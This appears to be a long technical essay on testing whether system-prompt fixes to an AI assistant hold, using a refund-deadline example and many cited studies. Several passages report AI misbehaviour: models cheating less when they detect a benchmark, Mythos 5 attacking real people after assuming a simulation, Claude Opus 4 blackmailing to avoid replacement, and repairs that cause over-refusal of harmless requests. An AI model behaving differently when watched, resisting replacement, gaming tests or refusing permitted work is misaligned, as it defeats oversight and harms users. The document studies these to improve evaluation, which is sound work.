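| What differed | Pairings | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

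Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, and heavy users often reused the same template. Messages from different places were very dissimilar, which is striking because they were all in English. But there were only nine places, and a few heavy users in each could account for much of the difference.

The size of a shift poorly predicted the harm it did. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between dates, but the mismatched model lost twice as often in the user-group comparison. This may be partly because, in the date comparison, the better-matched model was trained on all the months up to and including the evaluation month, so the two models shared much of their training data.

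The study is good evidence that P(x) changes, and that conversations from one country or one type of customer may be a poor sample of another's. It isn't evidence about how patches perform, because Seegmiller and Preum didn't test any changes to a system prompt. They also compared small models that were trained differently, whereas a support assistant uses the same model for everyone. The loss rates are relative, so they can't be read as failure rates. A model could lose 88% of comparisons by giving answers that are acceptable but slightly worse. A patched assistant might handle every region equally well, in which case a change in the mix of regions would do no harm.

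### A suite for more than one mix

A team can decide beforehand how many tests each kind of conversation gets, which statisticians call stratified sampling. It then reweights the results, as in importance sampling. The table shows two ways to divide 300 tests among conversations where refunds never come up, outright questions and disputes, and the 95% bounds if all the tests pass:

| Number of tests of each kind | Bound for disputes alone | Bound for first company | Bound for second company |
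|---|---|---|---|
| 240, 45 and 15 | 18% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 100, 100 and 100 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

The upper row copies the first company's mix and gives it the tightest overall bound. The lower row is worse for the first company but much better for the second and for anyone who wants to know about disputes.

Often a team knows the shares only roughly. Zhao suggests that where nobody can defend precise frequencies, the assessor should work with a range of plausible profiles. Suppose the refund team believes that refunds never come up in 50% to 80% of conversations, that customers ask outright in 15% to 25%, and that the deadline comes up in a dispute in 5% to 25%. It can get a bound that holds for every mix within these ranges:

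1. Take the highest plausible share of each kind, here 80%, 25% and 25%.
2. Multiply each share by 300, the number of clean tests that a 1% bound normally takes. This gives 240, 75 and 75 tests.
3. Run all 390. If every one passes, p is below 1% at 95% confidence, whichever mix within the ranges turns out to be right.

This works because each kind's share of use is then at most its number of tests divided by 300. If n(x) is the number of tests of kind x, p is at most Σ n(x) · q(x) / 300. A clean run limits Σ n(x) · q(x) to about 3, so p is at most about 3/300, or 1%. With 90 extra tests, the team can make a claim that covers both companies. A team with no idea of the mix would need 300 tests of each kind, or 900 in total.

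The calculation assumes that the tests within each kind resemble real conversations of that kind, and it covers only the kinds the team thought to list. OpenAI had a record of which personality each ChatGPT user had chosen, so it could find the group that accounted for most of the goblins. A service that records less may not be able to separate out the conversations where a problem is concentrated.

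### Users who want the assistant to fail

A team can treat conversations with ordinary customers as draws from a distribution that stays fixed during testing, because those customers don't choose their words to produce a failure. But someone who wants the assistant to fail looks for a message with a high q(x) and sends it. In the refund example, a customer who has missed the deadline might try to make the assistant state a later deadline, then hold the company to it.

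Suppose an odd phrasing makes the model give a wrong deadline half the time, but occurs in only one in a million ordinary conversations. It adds almost nothing to the failure probability p, and 300 random tests have only a 0.03% chance of including it. If somebody then posts the phrasing on a forum and 2% of customers try it, p rises by one percentage point, even though the model and the prompt haven't changed.

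An attacker who can easily make many attempts doesn't need a special phrasing. Many companies would be satisfied with a failure probability of 0.1%, but at that probability, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A random sample of last month's traffic accounts only for the attacks people tried that month, at that month's frequency. But attackers react to the patch. When one trick stops working, they try others, and when one works, they repeat it and tell other people. The frequency of attacks then depends on what the tests missed, and no sampling guarantee covers that. Widening the range of plausible profiles doesn't solve the problem, because a range that allows for any attack has to include a profile made up entirely of the assistant's worst case, and a test run with no failures sets no limit on how badly the assistant does on that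 case.

This is why Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate reliability from security, which requires a threat model (an account of the attackers and what they might do). Testers can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A refund team could similarly report that two experienced testers failed to get a wrong deadline in a day of trying. That would be useful evidence, but nobody could use it to calculate what share of next month's conversations will contain a wrong deadline.

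### Models that suspect a test

Even a test with the right conversations in the right proportions can mislead if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

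The 96% measures how often the possibility came up in the model's reasoning. A model can raise the possibility and dismiss it, or accept it and still give the same answer. The bound from a clean run is wrong only if the suspicion changes how often the model fails.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a blogger named cheema criticises Anthropic for blurring this difference in its report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to review transcripts of its behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a grading model found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages don't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much, and cheema argues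 that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either.

Running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test measures the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in 7% when an added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. If testing had the same effect on the refund assistant as that line had on Fable 5.2, wrong deadlines would be about five times as common in use as in the tests. A clean run of 300 tests would then support an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of wrong deadlines in use.

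That experiment is only an illustration. It used a single environment, peralice calls the results very tentative, and few tests are so easy to recognize as tests. The line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Still, OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend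 treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A test can still be representative when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a customer demands refunds on 400 kettles, the model may suspect a test, but it would also suspect one in real use, so the test still represents such conversations fairly. A customer account named "Test User 7" causes suspicion only in testing, so it can make the test unrepresentative.

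To check for the second problem, a developer can compare how often a model says it is being tested during tests and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for a new model, Beam, and found similar rates in its safety tests and in real use. The exception was a set of jailbreak attempts, where the model sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do. But this check detects only suspicion that the model states. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, so the absence of stated suspicion is weak evidence that the model had none.

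These studies mostly concern agents that could cheat or do damage, and the effect on a routine fact such as a refund deadline may be much smaller. The refund team can measure that effect with the old prompt, which gave a wrong deadline in 28% of disputes. It would run about 130 disputes with a line announcing a test and 130 without. If the line halved the failure rate, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The patched prompt fails too rarely for a comparison this small to detect such an effect.

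### Tests taken from real conversations

Sampling from real traffic addresses several of these problems. The team draws 300 billing conversations at random from last month's records instead of inventing them, removes personal details, and gives the customers' messages to the patched assistant. The sample then reflects last month's mix of conversations, and the messages keep their spelling mistakes, half-finished sentences and changes of subject. They also show fewer signs of being an invented test.

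*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this idea to ChatGPT. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their forecasts without seeing the outcomes. A team that replays its own traffic can check its method the same way, by writing down its expected failure rate before release and comparing it with the actual rate afterwards.

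Records of real traffic are rarely complete. The main experiments in the ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and Codex. The estimates therefore best represent the remaining traffic. Tests drawn from that traffic would not have included the Codex sessions in which employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins.

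Replaying a long conversation is harder than replaying a single question. In a dispute, the customer's second message responds to what the old assistant said. If the patched assistant says something different, the recorded message may no longer make sense as a reply. The team can replay the recorded conversation up to each point and test only the next answer, but this misses failures that build up over several turns. It can instead have another model play the customer from that point on, but then the rest of the conversation is invented rather than recorded.

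## How well system-prompt instructions hold in experiments

A team that tests only opening questions and short exchanges has to assume that the refund instruction works as well in the twentieth message of a dispute as in the first. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption by keeping an instruction fixed and changing the conversation or the prompt around it. Most use rules a program can check, such as a ban on bullet points, and few use fixes from a real product. Their results show what can make an instruction fail, but their failure rates aren't reliable estimates for an instruction about a refund deadline.

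### Long conversations

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an early experiment from 2024 in which LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself and drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 more recent models on simulated conversations of 50 turns. The simulated user sets a rule in the first message, then asks a series of everyday questions. With a single rule, the share of answers that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The drop was 38% with three rules from the start and 63% when the user added rules one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drop was at most 12% with one rule and 25% with three.

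The grading model wrongly marked about 11.5% of compliant answers as violations, so the models probably followed the rules more often than these scores suggest. That error doesn't explain the decline, because the grader judged every answer separately. A more serious limit here is that the rules came from the user, whereas a patch sits in the system prompt.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, put 12 models through a scripted software-debugging session. At turn 2 the model read eight formatting rules from a policy file. At a later turn the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. These are results for Mistral Large 3, from 30 trials at each depth:

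| Rule | Followed at turn 5 | At turn 16 | At turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but the data support a narrower claim. Compliance fell far for only two of the five prohibitions in this model. Another model, Qwen 3.5, added a required closing tag in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a different 2026 experiment, which gave models a second task to do at the same time. The second task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions and mostly hurt compliance with requirements about the end of the answer. A team therefore can't infer how well its own instruction will last from its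 type, and has to test that instruction late in a conversation.

Some models showed no decline. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of the 363 trials Gamage ran on it. In *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents that follow a set workflow, 24 of 26 configurations did worse as the conversation went on, but the decline was about three times as steep for models with public weights as for closed ones.

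Repeating the instruction often helps. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit by its second turn but kept to it again after a reminder, while GPT-4.1 kept to it throughout. Kutomanov cites a study in which repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points. A refund team could have its software restate the deadline every few turns, but would then need to test the assistant with those reminders.

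### Crowded prompts

System prompts tend to grow as developers add patches. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, counted an average of 5.1 checkable rules in prompts people had written for custom assistants.

Models follow all the rules in a crowded prompt less often partly because there are more rules to break. If a model follows each rule independently in 99% of answers, it follows 20 rules at once in only 82%. The refund patch's own rule would still hold in 99% of answers, so adding other rules harms the patch only if it makes each rule less reliable.

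With enough rules, models do fail to follow some of them. Kutomanov describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them. In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small older model, had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or with up to about half that many rules when the words to replace were most densely packed.

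All the rules in those experiments apply to the same answer, which is unusual in a product. Mu and colleagues tested something closer to a real prompt. They took the instructions for an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring certain text under a certain condition, then ran 100 tests at each setting. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules rose, although o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, did better than most. All five models date from early 2025 or before.

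*AGENTIF* (2025) found the same general decline in prompts for AI agents, both as the instructions got longer and as they contained more constraints. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and their placement in the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov reports that at 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule. The models may still have followed each individual rule most of the time. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 2% of its answers will follow them all.

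The choice of grader can hide how often models fail to follow instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. With ten, Kutomanov reports, the success rate was 65.7% when a model graded the answers and 21.3% when a program checked the same requirements. Single instructions also varied widely in difficulty. GPT-4o avoided forbidden words in 95% of answers but met one kind of character-count requirement in only 62%.

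### When the user wants something else

A model may follow a system-prompt instruction reliably until a user asks for the opposite. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose and answering in the JSON data format. They gave eight open-weight models one instruction from each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them.

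All eight models followed the instruction at least 94% of the time when the user didn't contradict it, but when the user did, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the best model. Testing only with cooperative users would have made all eight look about equally good.

The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to test whether models follow an instruction more often because it is in the system prompt. Three models did, three followed it less often, and two showed hardly any difference. One of those two, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software adds the text to the user's message.

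McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations, including many commercial ones, on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user, running each test five times. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these tests, compared with a 96.6% success rate on tests without a conflict. They kept to limits on topic or opinion in 93.8% of tests, but obeyed a ban on using any software tools in only 53.2%.

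Each of these tests has a single user message. A model might give in more often to a customer who argues for ten turns, but these tests don't measure how much more often. Mu and colleagues inserted examples of an unrelated task before the real test. Adding more examples made a Llama model abandon its system prompt more often when the examples were separate turns of conversation, but not when they were all in one long message. A team that imitates a long dispute by pasting it into one message may therefore overestimate how well its system prompt holds.

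### Small changes of wording

Firmer wording can make a model more likely to follow its system prompt when other instructions conflict with it. McCauley and colleagues ran 99 scenarios with three versions of each rule. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. For one weak model, Qwen 3 235B, compliance rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

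A still stricter version also told the model exactly how to refuse. The average then fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A longer instruction gives a model more ways to fail. Here, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal to pass, so the lower scores don't show that models broke the rule more often.

The same wording can also work on one model but not another. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that stressing the system prompt's authority raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

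Users' wording varies too. Kutomanov cites a benchmark that rewrites each task in several ways and credits a model only if it succeeds on every version. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than on the original wording, and 18.3% lower for GPT-5, the most robust model. But part of such a drop would appear even if wording made no difference. A model with an independent 95% chance of succeeding on each of four versions would succeed on all four only 81% of the time.

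In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) give a smaller estimate for recent models. They took 97 prompts from a safety benchmark, produced 1,836 altered versions and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the original but comply with the altered prompt. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In most of the others, either the alteration had changed what the prompt asked for or the model had not really complied.

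The models failed in 19 of 3,672 replies, or about 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same kind of harmful answer on all four reruns of one altered prompt, so at least that failure was not due to chance in sampling. Rerunning the original prompt would probably never have revealed it. The study tested refusals that developers had trained into the models, which may be more robust than a system-prompt instruction.

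### Prohibitions that reduce a behaviour without ending it

The experiments on formatting don't show what happens when a model has a strong reason to break a rule. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

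The researchers then added prohibitions to the system prompt, including "Do not jeopardize human safety" and a rule against using personal affairs as leverage, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the prohibitions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its corporate espionage rate from 96% to 75%.

The prohibitions reduced the behaviour, but these results fall far short of showing that it is now rare. The scenarios were extreme by design, and Anthropic had seen no such conduct in real deployments, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Milder scenarios, however, would have made it hard to tell whether the prohibitions worked. The Decoder reports that models mostly behaved safely when nothing threatened them and their goals did not conflict, so even a useless prohibition would have appeared to work almost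 every time in that setting.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, included the line about human safety as one of up to five conditions. It reports that a model that looked safe in the blackmail scenario cancelled an emergency call in another scenario, leaving a person to die. In 2026, Anthropic ran new simulations on later models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and still found cases where models acted against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

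### Faults that return in particular contexts

A fix can also remove a behaviour from the usual tests while leaving it in place elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with a fault called emergent misalignment. If developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, it may start to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried three remedies:

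1. **Dilution.** They mixed the bad examples with ordinary, harmless ones.
2. **Later training.** They trained the model on the bad examples first and on harmless ones afterwards.
3. **Inoculation prompting.** During training they added a system prompt that made the bad behaviour look requested, and they left it out afterwards.

All three remedies worked on standard questions, but the misaligned behaviour came back when the prompt resembled the training data. When GPT-4o had learned from a mixture that was 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format the same answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. After training on 10,000 harmless examples, the same instruction produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, so that remedy left much less of the behaviour.

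In one experiment on inoculation prompting, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question had a certain format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without the inoculation. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though the rate varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the system prompt had very similar wording.

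Unlike a behavioural patch, all three remedies change a model's training. Adding a line about refunds can't teach the model a new trigger, so the 25% and 100% figures don't indicate how often a patch will fail. They do show that a model can pass standard tests and still often return to a fault when it meets a particular cue. A patch is arguably weaker in one respect, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the instruction has to suppress the old behaviour again in each conversation.

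*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested something closer to a system-prompt fix. It searched for unwanted habits that models had picked up from accidental patterns in their training data, then repeated its tests on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts added. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

The work on inoculation also suggests that the wording of a new system prompt could by itself bring out a hidden habit. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude, but the risk may be smaller for Claude than in their main experiments. When they trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, which is closer to Anthropic's method, only the exact inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back.

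### Why instructions lose their hold

A common explanation for drift is that the instruction gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows, because the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text. Attention is the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier text when choosing each word. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis from the 2024 LLaMA study.

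Gamage also favours dilution as the explanation, but one of his controls fits it poorly. Adding 20 long descriptions of cloud-computing tools made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break more rules. Slightly longer descriptions with neutral content had 38% of that effect on Gemini and none on Llama. If length alone diluted the instruction, the neutral text should have increased rule-breaking at least as much.

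Models may also imitate their own earlier replies. A reply with bullet points stays in the conversation and serves as an example for the next one, and so does a reply with a required incident number. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this imitation from fading attention.

Some failures come too early in a conversation for forgetting to be the cause. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models broke constraints within six turns, when the conversation filled at most 6.3% of their context window. The paper suggests that the models were partly adapting to the user's latest message.

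When a system prompt and a user message conflicted, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict which one Llama 3.1 8B would follow with 97% accuracy from the model's internal activity just before it replied. Predictions based only on the kind of rule and the style of the two messages were 80% accurate. In a test with four kinds of conflict, the model followed the system prompt 53% of the time when they altered that activity in a chosen direction, up from 13%.

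These explanations predict different failures in the refund assistant. If attention fades, a long conversation about deliveries alone should weaken the instruction. If the model imitates itself, one wrong deadline should lead to more. If it adapts to the latest message, a customer who insists on 60 days could succeed in the first exchange.

### Newer models follow system prompts more reliably

The best models in these experiments did much better than the averages. When the system prompt and the user conflicted in McCauley and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and GPT 5.2 90.8%. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence in larger models. These tests date from July 2026 or earlier, and later models may do better.

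A failure rate of 1.7% in open conflicts might be acceptable for a refund assistant. If customers dispute the deadline in 5% of conversations and the assistant never fails in the others, it would fail in less than 0.1% of all conversations.

With the firmer wording, GPT 5.4 passed all 99 scenarios on all five runs. Even with this perfect score, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is between 0.6% and 3%, depending on how strongly the five runs of each scenario are correlated. The bound applies to conflicts like those in the benchmark, and other kinds can be harder. In the same study, Grok 4.20 resisted users 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions hidden in tool outputs only 61.2% of the time.

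### Choosing the test conditions

For the refund team, the first consequence is to test the instruction inside the full production prompt, with every other rule in place. Beyond that, the experiments point to at least four things worth varying:

| What to vary | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| When the deadline comes up | First message | After 20 real turns |
| The customer's attitude | Accepts the answer | Insists on a later deadline |
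| Wording | As the developer would ask | As customers write |
| Other instructions | Only the refund rule applies | Several rules apply to the same reply |

Tests that start from an easy conversation and change one thing at a time can miss failures, because difficulties can compound. In the *SEQUOR* conversations, models' adherence fell more with three rules than with one. Suppose the patched assistant gives a wrong deadline 5% of the time when a customer insists on a later one after 20 turns, and never otherwise. A suite that changes one thing at a time never combines a long conversation with an insistent customer, so it will find no failures however large it is.

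The team can instead test every combination. Four conditions with two versions each make 16 combinations, so running 19 tests of each takes 304 conversations. A quarter of these, 76, have an insistent customer late in the conversation, which gives a 98% chance of revealing the 5% fault. If nothing fails, the team can rule out an average failure rate above 2% for each version of each condition, since 152 tests cover it. For any single combination, the team can rule out only a failure rate above 15%.

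Such a suite contains a much higher share of difficult conversations than real use does, so the team has to weight the results by how often each kind of conversation occurs in real use before it estimates p. It should also run the old prompt through the same 304 conversations, to see in which conditions a clean result is evidence that the patch works. Some of the conversations should resemble the original complaints, because the model has already shown the fault in those contexts.

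## Damage to behaviour the patch was not meant to touch

A patch can completely remove the behaviour it targets and still make the product worse, because the system prompt is part of the input to every conversation. An instruction to state the refund deadline firmly might also make the assistant curt with customers who report a stolen card. A test suite about refunds would not detect this, however large it was, because it contains no conversations about stolen cards. Most reliability growth models assume that repairs introduce no new faults.

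In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt each of 36 personas. For each persona, they used prompts written for the other 35 and compared the model's replies with and without the instruction. On average, the replies differed detectably in 34.6 of the 35 sets of prompts. A line about refunds should have less effect, because a persona is meant to affect everything the model writes. A detectable difference may also be harmless. But a developer can't assume that an instruction affects only the subject it mentions.

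### Anthropic's length limit

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how an instruction to write less made the company's programming tool, Claude Code, worse at programming in April 2026.

Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. The company said the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. It reduced the text through training and changes to the product and prompt. One new line in Claude Code's system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or reads a file. The line also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

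Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, at first because of two other changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had made the model lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the tool or in its evaluations.

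While investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations than before, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. A score of 70% would fall to 67.9% in the first case and 67% in the second. It also doesn't say what the evaluation measured or how many tasks it contained. One bad result among many evaluations can occur by chance, although a drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic blames the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same instruction might have done less harm in another prompt.

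An earlier study, *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), found that asking for brevity could do harm. It tested 17 models on questions that included some based on satire and other false reports. When the system prompt asked for short answers, 11 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The effect of such an instruction also depends on the model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' answers by 15%.

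Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to measure their effects. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a staged release. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code instead of the one for testing new features. The broader evaluations will help only if they include the kinds of task that future instructions damage.

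### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's tests had a similar gap a year earlier, when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The update combined several training changes. OpenAI had tested them separately and thought each was beneficial, but it now believes that together they weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's evaluations before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the positive results. None of its release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which people may give to a model that flatters them.

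An OpenAI employee initially wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and had since found an "antidote". Willison (2025) published both prompts. The old one told the model to try to match the user's vibe, and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison later added that, according to OpenAI, the phrase about the user's vibe did not cause the problem and the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

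OpenAI also treats the new prompt as a stopgap until the older model was back. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to training and system prompts among the further remedies the company planned. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the model that stayed in production, and describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes to training. The prompt was therefore part of the remedy, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much flattery the prompt change removed.

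OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. In OpenAI's tests on a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer for free users and 75% rarer for paying users.

### Too many names, then too few

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that it started nearly every reply with their name. By December the complaint was the opposite. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that one user of the new GPT-6.2 had six conversations in which ChatGPT never used their name, though it knew it. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI said the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had "overcorrected". OpenAI then began releasing a fix.

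Bleuel's statement doesn't establish whether a system prompt was responsible, because "asked" could refer to a line in the prompt or to training. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid names unless the user asked for them, which suggests a prompt, but a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. If OpenAI carried an instruction written for one model over to the next, Anthropic's rule about model-specific instructions addresses this problem.

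A test that counts every unnecessary use of a name as a failure would give a perfect score to a model that never uses names. A developer who wants less of a behaviour has to set a lower limit as well as an upper one, such as a name in 5% to 20% of replies to users who have given one. The refund assistant needs the same kind of check, because it could avoid giving wrong deadlines by refusing to discuss deadlines at all, and a grader that checks only for wrong deadlines would pass it.

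### Harmless look-alikes

Overcorrection is most likely in conversations that resemble the ones the developer was fixing. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built a test for this. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given practical help with a harmful request, such as making a weapon. A language model then wrote 29 new prompts around each of these requests:

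- 19 harmful variants, made by paraphrasing, translating, or changing punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- 5 harmless prompts that reused its most alarming words.

A good repair makes the model refuse the original and its harmful variants while still answering the harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods on four of the models, with 50 original requests for each. All four methods change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, and leave its prompt alone. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a general test of exam questions. These are some of the results:

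| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless look-alikes answered, before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2%, 81.5% | 97.1%, 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1%, 92.5% | 98.6%, 94.2% | −4.88 points |
| AdaSteer, Gemma 3 4B | 18.2%, 87.6% | 98.8%, 86.7% | −4.00 points |
| AST, Gemma 3 4B | 18.2%, 87.1% | 98.8%, 28.4% | −17.20 points |

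In the first row, the repaired model lost almost nothing on the general test, yet it refused about 130 more of the 500 harmless look-alikes. In the second row, the model lost nearly five points on MMLU but still answered most of the look-alikes, so neither test can replace the other. In the last two rows, both methods stopped about the same share of harmful prompts on the same model, but AST made it refuse far more harmless ones, so overcorrection depends on more than how effective the repair is.

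These percentages don't carry over to system prompts, because the methods work differently and the models were small. The grader also disagreed with human reviewers on about 7% of the replies they checked. But a developer needs no access to a model's activations to borrow the test design. For the refund patch, it could look like this:

| Type of test | Customer's message | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
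| Variant of the original complaint | "got this 3 wks ago, too late to send back??" | 30 days from purchase |
| Same structure, another subject | "How many days do I have to register my warranty?" | The warranty period |
| Same words, another question | "You approved my refund on Monday. How many days will it take?" | The time a payment takes |

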